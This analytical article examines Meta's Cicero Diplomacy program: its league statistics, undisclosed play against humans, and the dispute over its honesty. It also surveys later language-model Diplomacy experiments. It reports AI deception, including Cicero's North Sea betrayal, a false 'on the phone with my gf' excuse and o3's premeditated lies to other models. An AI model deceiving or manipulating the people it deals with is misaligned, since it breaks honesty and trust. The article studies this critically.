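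Brown later moved toward the second reading. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, Brown recalled long believing that a program must explicitly model the other players, as Cicero does. By then, Brown thought sufficiently capable models would learn to understand other people's motives on their own. Brown still saw an advantage in Cicero's design. Concrete planned actions controlled what the language model wrote, so people could see what the system was trying to do, and Brown recalled that many safety researchers had liked it for that reason.

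Marcus and Davis were right about how Cicero worked, and their caution about general language ability was justified in 2022. But a single success is not enough to support their broader suggestion that machine learning may be most valuable inside highly structured systems. Cicero proved that a hand-built hybrid could play Diplomacy with people, but it could not show that other kinds of systems would fail.

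## Cicero's 40 games in the online blitz league

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games on webDiplomacy against 82 different people. The games took 72 hours, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages, more than one a minute. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with the 14.3% each player would get if all seven shared them equally. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a small tournament within the league.

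The score is too high to be luck, but Cicero achieved it in a new and very fast format, against anonymous players of mixed ability who did not know that a program was playing.

### A league five weeks old

Markus Zijlstra, who ran the blitz games, described them that fall in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2022). Zijlstra and Karthik Konath held the first ones in early July on an existing Discord server, and the league got its own server on July 17, about five weeks before Cicero's first game. By the end of September, the league had more than 200 members, who had finished over 50 games, or about five a week. Cicero also played about five games a week, so it was probably in most of the league's games during the eight weeks it played.

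Zijlstra and Konath also co-wrote the Cicero paper. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official wrote that the team had "joined a league designed by members of the active online Diplomacy community". This is true but omits that the people running the league worked on Cicero. In the same session, Andrew Goff did credit Zijlstra with organizing the event. Zijlstra's magazine article, written while Cicero was playing, does not mention an AI. Nothing suggests that anyone arranged the games in Cicero's favor, but the league was closer to an experiment run by the team than to an outside competition.

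Zijlstra argued that five-minute turns leave time to negotiate because typing lets a player keep several conversations going at once, while someone at a real table has to finish one before starting the next. Zijlstra was answering players who assumed there would be no time, so that blitz would be much like the silent game. The message counts mostly support Zijlstra. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. If a game ran for all sixteen turns, that is about 18 messages a turn, or three in each of its six conversations. Three messages are enough for two players to agree on a joint attack, but leave little room for them to question each other about it.

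### "More than double"

Meta announced that Cicero had scored more than double the human players' average. The same claim is on Meta AI's *AI GAMEPLAY* page, and *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated it.

The claim is correct. Brown and colleagues list each opponent's average score and number of games with Cicero. Together these opponents filled 240 seats, six in each of the 40 games, and averaged 12.4% per seat. But nobody needed the list to work this out, because Cicero's 25.8% left 74.2% for the other six players, or 12.4% each. If Cicero's average is *s*, the ratio is

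$$\frac{s}{(1-s)/6} = \frac{6s}{1-s}$$

The ratio is 1 at the equal share, reaches 2 when *s* is 25%, and is 2.09 at Cicero's score.

Cicero scored 1.8 times the equal share. For most purposes the equal share is a better comparison, because an ordinary member of the league would have expected to score that in Cicero's seat.

### How much 40 games can show

Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error for the 25.8%, but the supplement contains enough to estimate one. In a set of 280 simulated games, a weaker version of Cicero happened to average exactly 25.8%, and Brown and colleagues give that figure a margin of ±1.5 points. If this is a standard error, as the margins in the Diplodocus tournament were, the margin for 40 games is

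$$1.5 \times \sqrt{280/40} \approx 4 \text{ points}$$

Cicero's true average in this league could then plausibly have been between 18% and 34%. That whole range is above the equal share, and the measured score is almost three standard errors above it. The score would still be two standard errors above the equal share with a standard error of about 5.5 points, which comes from the largest spread the scoring system allows for an average player. Cicero was almost certainly better than the league's average player.

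The claim that Cicero scored "more than double" its opponents' average is much less certain. It requires a true average above 25%, and Cicero's measured average was less than one percentage point above that. With a true average of 18%, Cicero would score 1.3 times its opponents' average, and with 34%, 3.1 times. In another 40 games, Cicero would have had only a slightly better than even chance of doubling its opponents' average again.

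The rankings are even less certain, because most people played far fewer games than Cicero. Nine people had higher averages. Six of them played Cicero only once, and the other three played two, four and eleven games. The one who played eleven averaged 35.1% and was the only regular player to finish above Cicero. That lead of nine points is only about one standard error over so few games, so it is unclear which of them was better.

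The "top 10%" claim depends little on the minimum number of games used to rank participants. Cicero ranked 4th among the 46 participants who played at least two games and 3rd among the 34 who played at least three. Among all 83 participants, it ranked 10th, in the top 12%.

A more serious problem is that the ranking includes only games with Cicero in them. Each person's average comes from games in which Cicero took about a quarter of the points, while Cicero never played against itself. A rough correction is to multiply every human average by 14.3/12.4, because the average person's score would have risen from 12.4 to 14.3 if another person had replaced Cicero. Cicero would then rank 7th of 46 instead of 4th, and 4th of 19 instead of 2nd among the regulars. Two of the people who would overtake it would lead by only half a point, so these positions are also approximate. They suggest that Cicero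 was among the league's stronger players, but not that it was clearly near the very top.

### Who the opponents were

The list of scores also gives some idea of how strong the opponents were. This table groups them by how often they played with Cicero:

| Games with Cicero | People | Seats filled | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37 | 37 | 10.7% |
| Two to four | 27 | 74 | 9.6% |
| Five or more | 18 | 129 | 14.4% |
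| All | 82 | 240 | 12.4% |

People who played only a few times and did badly filled nearly half the seats. Of the 37 who played Cicero once, 13 scored nothing. The 18 regulars did considerably better, averaging about an equal share even with Cicero in every game. With the same rough correction as before, they would have averaged nearly 17% without Cicero. Cicero's score was about one and a half times that adjusted average. Some of the regulars' advantage may be luck, since people who win their first games are more likely to come back.

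One opponent, who posted on Reddit as Specialist-Regret241, said that the players covered "a pretty wide range of skill" and that none were among those the hobby considers the best, but thought that some who had helped to test and design the format were pretty good. The same person claimed to be a generally poor player who had done better than Cicero in two games out of three, though so few games can't show much. MetaAI_Official replied that the league included newcomers and experienced people who had done well in other tournaments.

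The team itself could have provided stronger opposition. Hood (2022), in *Tanya Gill Takes Dipcon*, reports that Goff, a multiple world champion, finished second at that year's North American championships and Noam Brown third. Bakhtin and colleagues include excerpts from test games between Cicero and members of the team, but do not give the games' scores.

Cicero therefore met the first two of the four standards of performance. It could finish games with legal orders, and it did better than average online players, at least in blitz. It may have met the third, matching experts, since it outscored most of the league's regulars, some of whom had done well elsewhere. But it never faced six experts at once in this league. These games could not test the fourth standard, beating the best players. Bakhtin and colleagues call the result "strong human-level performance", which is fair if "human" means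 a typical person who plays blitz online.

### The tournament

Cicero came first in the tournament, which had eight games and 21 participants. Players could enter at most six games and were ranked by their average score in their best three.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Eight games have 56 seats. Six participants played at least five games each, so they filled between 30 and 36 of the seats, and the other 15 averaged fewer than two games each. Only three games counted for each player, so someone who played six could drop the worst three, while most of those 15 can't have played even three. The serious contenders were probably the six frequent players and perhaps a few others.

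Winning the tournament under those conditions is consistent with Cicero's other results but adds little to them. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the tournament as part of the league, which suggests that its games are among the 40. If they are, the win is not separate evidence.

### Opponents who did not know

webDiplomacy informs its users that it takes part in AI research and that some types of game include AI players. The team did not tell Cicero's opponents that it was in their games. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass for a person, and they also had evidence that people treat a known bot differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, several people said they had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it, though they often failed. Loeb had run into similar prejudice against computers thirty years before. When the experiment was over,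 the team told all the participants, asked for their consent before publishing their conversations, and gave them ways to contact the researchers.

Players didn't know Cicero was an AI and had no reason to single it out, which made its score a better measure of its skill at the game. But Kokotajlo's objection about unsuspecting opponents still applies, and there is no way to estimate from the league results how many points Cicero would have lost if its opponents had known.

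No in-game message showed that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. After one game, a player said in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the others did not follow this up, and Cicero went undetected. The suspicion was plausible, because Meta had openly held a tournament with its program for the silent game on the same website, and Hood had written about it that March in *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game*.

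Still, going unnoticed is easier than passing a Turing test. Players with a vague suspicion had little reason to spend part of a five-minute turn pursuing it, and they may never have written it down. The chat after the game was riskier for Cicero because players had time to discuss each other's play. According to Goff, the team considered ways for Cicero to join in, such as having a person write its messages, but all of them felt like faking it.

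### Opponents who could not remember

Players could not see each other's usernames during a game. Zijlstra thought this was the main reason people in the league took betrayal so lightly. A player could attack an ally without worrying about the next game, and nobody began a game with friends or enemies. As a result, play was unusually treacherous, with frequent stabs and few long alliances.

Anonymity removed the effect of players' reputations, which are a large part of what makes Diplomacy difficult in clubs and tournaments. Two people played Cicero eleven times each and had no reliable way of recognizing it. If players had been named, the two could have compared notes on how it behaved.

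For example, opponents might have noticed that Cicero did not hold grudges. Emily Dinan, a co-author of the paper, explained on Reddit that many people hurt their own position to take revenge, whereas Cicero was designed to do what was best for itself. That is an advantage in a single anonymous game, but it could become a weakness in a long series of games under one name, because opponents might learn that betraying Cicero was safer than betraying a vengeful person.

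Anonymity also protected the human players, so it did not give Cicero an unfair advantage within the league. But it makes the result a poor guide to games in which the same people play each other repeatedly.

### Mistakes that a short turn can hide

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contained grounding errors, contradicted its own plans or were strategically unwise. They suspect that these mistakes did not reveal it as an AI because the players were in a hurry and people make similar mistakes. This seems plausible. The researcher who played Italy in a test game noticed when Cicero contradicted itself about Venice, but someone with six conversations open and two minutes left might have ignored the contradiction or taken it for a typing error.

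The paper also acknowledges that Cicero did not plan its relationships beyond the current turn and had a short memory. Dinan said the models for writing messages and predicting moves could take in only a fixed amount of text, usually the last few turns of conversation. By 1906, a promise from 1902 would probably have dropped out, even if the other player still remembered it.

All of these weaknesses mattered less in blitz. A player who can't plan a relationship six years ahead loses little if most alliances break within two or three, and the games ended in 1908 anyway. The early finish also left less time for the late stage, when players must unite to stop a leader. SearchBot had handled that stage badly in games without messages.

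But the short turns also limited how many moves Cicero could consider and how many of its doubtful messages it could reject. A slower game might therefore not have lowered its score, although there are good reasons to expect that it would have.

The team had first planned to test Cicero in games with 24-hour turns. MetaAI_Official told a player that one such game can take months, so the researchers could not collect enough of them. Dinan expected the slow format to be harder for the language model. People send about as many messages as in blitz, but much longer ones, and they have time to question a strange remark, which could lead the program into further mistakes.

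Goff pointed out a different problem: a player who answers within five minutes at any hour would seem odd, so a program would have to hide that it was always available. He thought the hardest test might be in between, with turns of 15 to 30 minutes. Players would then write longer, more complicated messages but still have to respond quickly to each other.

### Later games

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes the main later trial with people, two dozen games involving Cicero and human players, who spent more than 200 hours on them in total and marked the messages they thought were deceptive. Cicero again consistently outplayed the people, which makes it less likely that it did well in 2022 only because of some peculiarity of the league. But the players spent only about eight or nine hours per game between them, so these were not slow games either. The study was mainly about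 how well Cicero communicated, rather than whether it won.

A recorded blitz game also shows a player called CaptainMeme against six copies of Cicero. Marginal Revolution introduced him as a professional Diplomacy player and found it interesting that the commentary treats the programs simply as six very good opponents. However, NADF's *Fogel Tops Virtual Diplomacy League* page identifies Captain Meme as Zijlstra, the organizer of the blitz games and a member of the Cicero team, so the commentary is not an independent endorsement. A single game would be weak evidence in any case.

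Nobody appears to have published a trial of Cicero in games with day-long turns or against a full table of champions. The team released the program's code and models, so other researchers could in principle run one. The hardware requirements may have discouraged them, since Cicero used seven machines with eight graphics processors each in the league. A slow game would need less computing power at any one moment. But the organizers would still have to find six experts willing to play for months, and repeat this for enough games to produce a meaningful average.

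## Whether Cicero's talk won games, and whether it was honest

Cicero's league score depended on both its choice of moves and its talk, and nobody could tell from the score how much each had contributed. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan of the University of Maryland and eight colleagues tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the 2024 study of two dozen games between people and Cicero. They concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy. Their measurements also bear on whether Cicero was as honest as Meta said.

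### Games against a known program

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the blitz league, and games usually ended after fourteen turns. Unlike the people in the league, these players knew in advance they would face a program.

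A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero had 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. Per seat, Cicero won 20% of the time and people won 6%. Cicero also finished with more supply centers than people did, on average, whichever power it played. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 centers against 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

The result partly answers Kokotajlo's objection that Cicero had matched people only when they did not know about it. But each person in these games faced three to five copies of Cicero, which may cooperate unusually well with each other. A single copy playing against six people who knew about it could do much worse.

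### From messages to checkable promises

To find out whether players kept their promises, the researchers first had to extract the promises from ordinary chat. They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that represents a sentence as a diagram of concepts and the relations between them. Annotators translated 8,878 messages from earlier human games into AMR, with added concepts for Diplomacy such as betraying an ally. About half the messages, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained nothing about moves. Only 598 spelled out every detail. In the rest, players left out details the recipient could work out from the board, such as which unit they meant.

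The researchers then trained a program to do the translation. Its agreement with human annotators improved from 22.8 to 66.6 on a standard scale from 0 to 100, so the program is usable but still makes plenty of mistakes.

With the messages in this form, they could define two events:

- **A broken commitment.** A player promises or agrees to give an order, and that order is missing from the player's final orders.
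- **A successful persuasion.** One player suggests an order to another. The order was not in the second player's plan before the negotiation, but it is in the final orders.

For example, Germany plans to move to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment. To record what players planned before they talked, the researchers had people enter provisional orders each turn and logged Cicero's intents.

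| Sender | Recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person | Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The researchers concluded that people were both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The finding on deception depends on counting broken commitments per message. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, so both broke nearly the same number of commitments per seat (1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people). The detector used for these counts was also unreliable. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, they agreed with only 20 of the 39 cases it had flagged and found eight it had missed.

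The persuasion measure was more accurate, with 81% of the cases it flagged being correct. By this measure, people persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. In 52% of survey responses, players disagreed with the statement "I was able to make plans with the AIs", compared with 31% for the same statement about other players. However, people knew that some of their opponents were programs. They may have rejected good suggestions because they thought a program had sent them, which would lower Cicero's rate however well it wrote. The measure also doesn't count messages that keep an ally from changing a helpful plan.

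### Lies, suspicions and recognition

People also labeled each message they sent or received as true or a lie, a method that Peskov, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). The players marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero. Lies made up 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more often because they believed it did not hold grudges.

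Players also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. This is poor evidence that Cicero lied more. Only five of the 162 messages from other people that players marked were actually lies, and marking 162 at random would have caught about three.

The labels also reveal a gap in the broken-commitment measure. In one sample, experts recognized only three of the 75 messages that senders had marked as lies, and picked out 13 others that the senders had considered honest. In one conversation, England wrote that it was holding London and marked this as true, then moved the London army to Edinburgh. The detector can't catch the many deliberate lies that concern friendship instead of moves, such as when Italy falsely welcomes an alliance with Turkey. Cicero didn't label its own messages, so the study can compare how often people and Cicero broke promises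 about moves, but not how often they lied.

The players also guessed which opponents were Cicero. The researchers scored the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of the programs that players found. The average was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end of the game, or 0.77 at the end for people playing Cicero for the first time. The researchers concluded that people could reliably identify Cicero. But roughly two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so by the usual formula, someone who labeled all six opponents as Cicero would score about 0.8. The rise during a game might show that players learned to recognize Cicero, or only that they labeled more opponents as programs. Players agreed with "I am able to identify all AIs" in 12 of 42 survey responses.

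### What happened when Cicero could say less

To test whether talking helped, the researchers ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats. In each, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and four stayed silent. The three wrote normal English in 60 games. In another 60, only the content about game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old human games, matched to the year and to the powers sending and receiving them.

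Neither kind of meaningful message did significantly better than random messages. Messages limited to game actions did best, adding an estimated 0.2 supply centers, with a 95% interval from 0.5 fewer to 0.9 more. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. The researchers saw this as further evidence that Cicero's strategy mattered more than its communication.

The test does not rule out a meaningful benefit from talking. The average seat ends with about 4.9 centers, so an extra 0.9 would be nearly a fifth more. Copies of Cicero also have less to gain from talking than strangers do, because they use the same models and can predict each other well without it. The comparison with France mainly shows how unequal the powers are.

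The biggest limitation is that no people took part. Human players might refuse to work with someone who stays silent or writes nonsense, and might agree to attack that player. Meta's component tests also suggest that staying silent could hurt a player, because the programs that imitated people favored a player who wrote a lot. The researchers planned five to ten games between people and a Cicero limited to messages about moves, but had not played them when the paper came out.

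Cicero probably did not win by being unusually persuasive, since people were better at persuading. The study can't rule out that Cicero had to talk reasonably well for people to accept it as an ally, or that it would have done badly if it had talked poorly.

### Offers that are too good to be true

The same group later used Cicero's planner to look for lies told by people. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, describe a method called CTRL-D that examines proposals for signs of a scam. Suppose Italy asks Austria to move its army out of Trieste to attack Serbia, and promises to stay in Tyrolia. CTRL-D asks three questions:

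1. **Bait:** How much would Austria gain by making the move if Italy kept its promise?
2. **Switch:** How much worse off would Austria be if it made the move and Italy took Trieste?
3. **Edge:** How much more would Italy gain from its attack because Austria had moved?

Let *A* be Austria's own plan and *Â* the move Italy suggests. Let *Î* be Italy's promised move and *I* its attack. With *u* as a player's expected score, estimated by Cicero's value network, the three quantities are

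$$\text{bait} = u_{\text{Aus}}(\hat A,\hat I) - u_{\text{Aus}}(A,\hat I)$$
$$\text{switch} = u_{\text{Aus}}(\hat A,\hat I) - u_{\text{Aus}}(\hat A,I)$$
$$\text{edge} = u_{\text{Ita}}(\hat A,I) - u_{\text{Ita}}(A,I)$$

A small neural network combines these numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording and decides whether the message is deceptive.

The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, including 80 that their senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, including 41 that contained no explicit proposal for it to analyze. For comparison, they gave the same messages and the moves Cicero predicted to Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model. Llama flagged 45.5% of the messages and caught 55% of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of its flags were right.

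CTRL-D's warnings are probably worth heeding, though 20 flags are too few to establish 95% accuracy. The researchers hoped it would catch as many lies as possible, so that players would stop and think, but it fell well short of that. They have not tested whether the warnings help people during a game.

CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of a larger set of webDiplomacy messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those flags correct. The reviewers compared the sender's promises with the sender's final orders, so a player who made a sincere promise and later dropped it counts as a liar. Much of the dispute about Cicero is over whether that standard is fair.

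### "Largely honest"

In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a news story about the two dozen games, co-author Jonathan May said that how much the model deceives is an important and difficult question. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta had written that they reached human-level play by controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta promoted honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player, and Vice went further with the headline *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*.

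Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception*, a survey that the journal Patterns published in 2024. They read transcripts of Cicero's games and called the program "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own. They also hold that a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it.

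Their main example comes from a game that Cicero won as France, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a LessWrong post that criticizes both sides, retells the exchange message by message:

1. Cicero discusses an attack on the North Sea with Germany, and asks which of them should move there.
2. Cicero tells England that it will support England in the North Sea if anyone attacks.
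3. After England accepts this, Cicero tells Germany to go ahead, adding that England thinks it has French support.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it offered England the alliance only after planning the attack with Germany. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats their reading.

Meta's team answered the general charge on Reddit in December 2022, before Park and colleagues published theirs. MetaAI_Official wrote that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust. It said Cicero might change its plans after discussing them with other players, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff added that Cicero "lied" only by accident. The team could see Cicero's plans during games, and Goff said its messages matched those plans when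 it sent them, but the plans later changed.

### What the North Sea messages can show

The sequence of the messages doesn't prove premeditation, because Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message. When it wrote to England, its latest plan may have included an order to support the English fleet. That single order would have matched the promise exactly, because in Diplomacy, supporting a unit that stays where it is matters only if someone attacks it.

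England's reply could then have changed the plan. If England trusts France, it is less likely to defend against France and Germany, which makes attacking England a better move. The planner then switches to the attack and drops the support. A series of sincere plans could thus produce the same messages as a plot, with England's trust causing the betrayal.

Another possibility is that Cicero never planned to support England, and the filter that checked messages against its plan failed to catch the false promise. Determining which happened would require knowing Cicero's intent when it wrote to England, which the transcript alone doesn't show.

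The least likely explanation is that Cicero planned the deception in advance. Its planner chose moves and did not plan a series of messages to win England's trust and then exploit it. One comment on the forum GreaterWrong, *There doesn't need to be a deception module or a deception neuron*, compares the language model to a press secretary who is told only the current plan, and not that a betrayal is being considered.

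The last message to Germany is still awkward for Meta, because the dialogue model had access to all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with England, and it described England's mistaken belief to the player who would benefit from it. Even if Cicero changed its plan before each message, the result for England was the same. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that such changes are technically possible, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception.

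### Three ways to mislead an ally

A player can mislead an ally by announcing a plan it does not have, by making a sincere promise and later breaking it, or by withholding something the ally needs to know. Cicero's design worked against false announcements but allowed the other two.

**False statements about present plans.** Cicero's planner chose one set of orders for Cicero at a time, partly to keep its messages consistent with its moves. The training labels and filters described earlier served the same purpose. These measures reduced false statements but did not eliminate them. Brown and colleagues tested the plan filter on messages from an early version of Cicero, and seven contradictions would have remained among about 760 messages, or just under 1%. At 128 messages per game, that is about one false statement per game. This very rough estimate suggests that such statements were uncommon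 but not negligible.

Cicero's design did not require it to keep its promises. A promise affected its final orders only by making the promised move more likely under the anchor policy. If people who make a certain promise keep it 19 times out of 20, Cicero's rule for choosing orders would lead it to break that promise for any gain above 0.003 × log(19), or about 0.9 percentage points of expected score. To estimate the gain, Cicero used the conversation to predict the other players' orders for that turn. But the network that valued the resulting positions received no messages, so it couldn't account for how a broken promise might hurt Cicero on later turns.

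Park and colleagues give two more examples of this kind. Cicero, as France, agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon suggested to Germany that the two of them attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. This may not have been the real reason, because the planner could not pass its reasons to the dialogue model.

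Meta's defense that Cicero meant what it wrote is weaker for long-term promises. The planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people predicted the moves after that. If Cicero promised a three-year alliance, it was writing the kind of thing a human player would write in that position. The promise was not a lie about its plans, because it had no plan that far ahead.

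Cicero's design encouraged it to mislead by omission. Brown and colleagues wrote that good communication in Diplomacy "exercises discretion about the information revealed", and their filter against leaks scored each candidate message by how well Cicero's planned orders would do after the recipient had read it. If Cicero was about to attack, a message that left the victim relaxed would score higher than one that led the victim to defend. The filter therefore discarded some messages because they were not misleading enough, although Cicero did not write messages in order to mislead people.

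One of Park and colleagues' examples fits none of these categories. Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied, "I am on the phone with my gf." The false claim had nothing to do with moves, so neither the planner nor the check against its plan could catch it. Cicero's developers had compiled a list of blocked phrases to catch such inventions, but it missed this one. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

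### How far each side is right

What Cicero told other players about its orders for the current turn can reasonably be called "largely honest", but that phrase overstates how far they could rely on it. Cicero could replan a minute later and drop a promise for a small gain, and a filter made it less likely to warn them. Meta disclosed both the replanning and the filter in its paper, but its public claims about honesty made Cicero sound more trustworthy than those details suggest.

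Calling Cicero an "expert liar" is also an exaggeration. Park and colleagues found striking examples of deception, but did not count how often it happened or compare Cicero with the people it played. The best evidence comes from the two dozen later games, even though the detector was unreliable. In those games, Cicero broke promises about half as often per message as people did, and about as often per game. Diplomacy players expect some betrayal.

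*We need to talk about Cicero* also objects to the rule that an honest player must keep every promise. Someone who agrees to share an apartment and then gets a dream job in another city has not lied by backing out. But most people would expect that person to tell the other tenant promptly, and Cicero had no rule for telling an ally when its plans changed.

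## General-purpose language models at the Diplomacy board, 2023 to 2026

Cicero's developers designed and trained it specifically for Diplomacy. From 2023, researchers tried the cheaper approach of having a general-purpose language model handle both negotiation and planning. By 2025, such models could finish full-press games without any special training. But in the main tests, they played against other language models, so it is hard to tell how they would do against people.

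Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 study, used general-purpose models without training them on the game. It changed the rules so that players earned points each year for keeping fewer units than they had supply centers, which rewarded peace. The models exchanged messages and did well together, although a hostile player could exploit them. The study measured cooperation and did not show that the models could beat other players.

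Richelieu (2024) also negotiated. It built up experience by playing copies of itself, without human game records, and its developers reported that it did better than Cicero when the two played each other. DipLLM (2025), a language model trained on Diplomacy, played the version without negotiation, and its developers reported that it beat Cicero at that version. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that both programs still needed preparation specific to the game.

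Cicero is a useful opponent because it has a record against people. But a program's results against other programs may not predict how it would do against people. SearchBot, for example, did well against people but terribly against copies of DORA. A program that beats Cicero may have found a weakness that people don't share.

### Every's eighteen models

The media and software company Every launched AI Diplomacy on June 5, 2025. In it, seven language models at a time play a full game. Alex Duffy built it to find out which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. It used 18 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and several other developers.

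OpenAI's o3 stood out for its deceptions. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, a newsletter summary of dozens of games, describes one in which o3 played Italy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. For more than 40 game years, o3 told different players different lies and claimed to be Germany's ally while working to bring Germany down. On another occasion, when Gemini looked likely to win, o3 led a coalition to stop it, secretly protected it from elimination, and then won at the last moment.

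Anthropic's Claude models tended to choose peace, even when that meant certain defeat. DeepSeek's R1 changed its personality depending on the country it was playing, and it opened one game with the threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight". Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote 300-word messages as England and was eliminated early.

These stories are weak evidence about which model plays best. If "dozens" means 36 games, the 18 models filled 252 seats, an average of 14 each, or two with each power. The models also faced different opponents. A game still undecided after 40 in-game years, five times as long as Cicero's league games, suggests that none of the players was very good at winning.

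The stories are better evidence that o3 deceived on purpose. Outsiders had only Cicero's messages and had to guess at the plan behind them. According to the launch text for AI Diplomacy, Every also exposed the models' thinking behind each move. In the version of the software that Duffy and colleagues describe, each model must record after each round of negotiation which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. If Italy promises an alliance and records a plan to attack in the same turn, the promise was false when Italy made it. But the instruction reminds the model that it can break its word, so it may encourage some of the lying it reveals.

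Every's contrast between o3 and Claude also confuses honesty with peacefulness. The best players rarely lie, according to Cicero's team, but they still attack when an attack would help them. A model that won't attack an ally will struggle to reach 18 centers however truthful it is, so Claude's defeats don't show that honesty loses games.

One later measurement does fit the description of Claude. Duffy and colleagues had each model rate the other powers on a scale from enemy to ally. As most models gained supply centers, they increasingly rated the other players as enemies. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, and Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) describes it as softening as it grew stronger. But the ratings show only what Claude wrote about the other players, and a model can still attack a power it rates as friendly.

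### Turning the board into text

Duffy and colleagues turned the project into a more careful experiment. They first published the work in August 2025 and presented it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Their main product is a harness, the software that shows a model the board, passes on its messages and submits its orders. They wanted one that worked even with small models, including some that run on a home computer. A turn goes roughly like this:

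1. The software lists every unit and supply center and the orders from earlier turns. It adds the model's current goals and entries from its private diary.
2. For each of the model's units, it lists the neighboring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centers the model does not own, with the shortest routes to them. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the text points out the Austrian fleet next door in Trieste.
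3. All seven models send messages at the same time, to chosen players or to everyone. The main tests had three rounds of this per turn.
4. Each model sums up the talks in its diary, updates its goals and rates the other powers. The instructions warn that it won't have the full conversation when it writes its orders.
5. The software lists legal orders. The model explains its reasoning and then gives an order for each unit. If it takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the software asks again, and in the end makes the unit hold.

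A person gets most of the information in step 2 by looking at the map. Language models are bad at working it out from a list of place names, so the software does it for them. In the published example, the software wrongly lists Tyrolia, which is not a supply center, as an unowned one.

The text makes it easier to ask for help than to give it. A sample entry for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol lists the Turkish and Austrian units that could support each of the fleet's moves. But the list of legal orders in step 5 includes only supports for the model's own units. To support Austria into Bohemia, a model playing Italy has to work out for itself that the order is possible and how to write it. Most alliances depend on trading support, so this omission may make the models look like worse partners than they are.

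The 30-second limit could also hurt models that reason at length before answering. Cicero took up to 30 seconds on a single message, but a model here has to choose all its orders in that time.

### Twenty games as France

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games. The other six powers were always copies of Devstral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. Games ended in 1925 if nobody had won by then. They scored each game with this formula:

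$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

Here *Y*<sub>alive</sub> is the year the model was eliminated, or the final year if it survived, and *C* is the number of supply centers it held then. *W* is 1 if the model won and 0 if not, so the last term rewards an early win. The published scores make sense only if the years count from 1900. A model eliminated in 1910 then scores 10, one that survives to 1925 with six centers scores 31, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centers scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

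Duffy and colleagues report these averages:

| Model playing France | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
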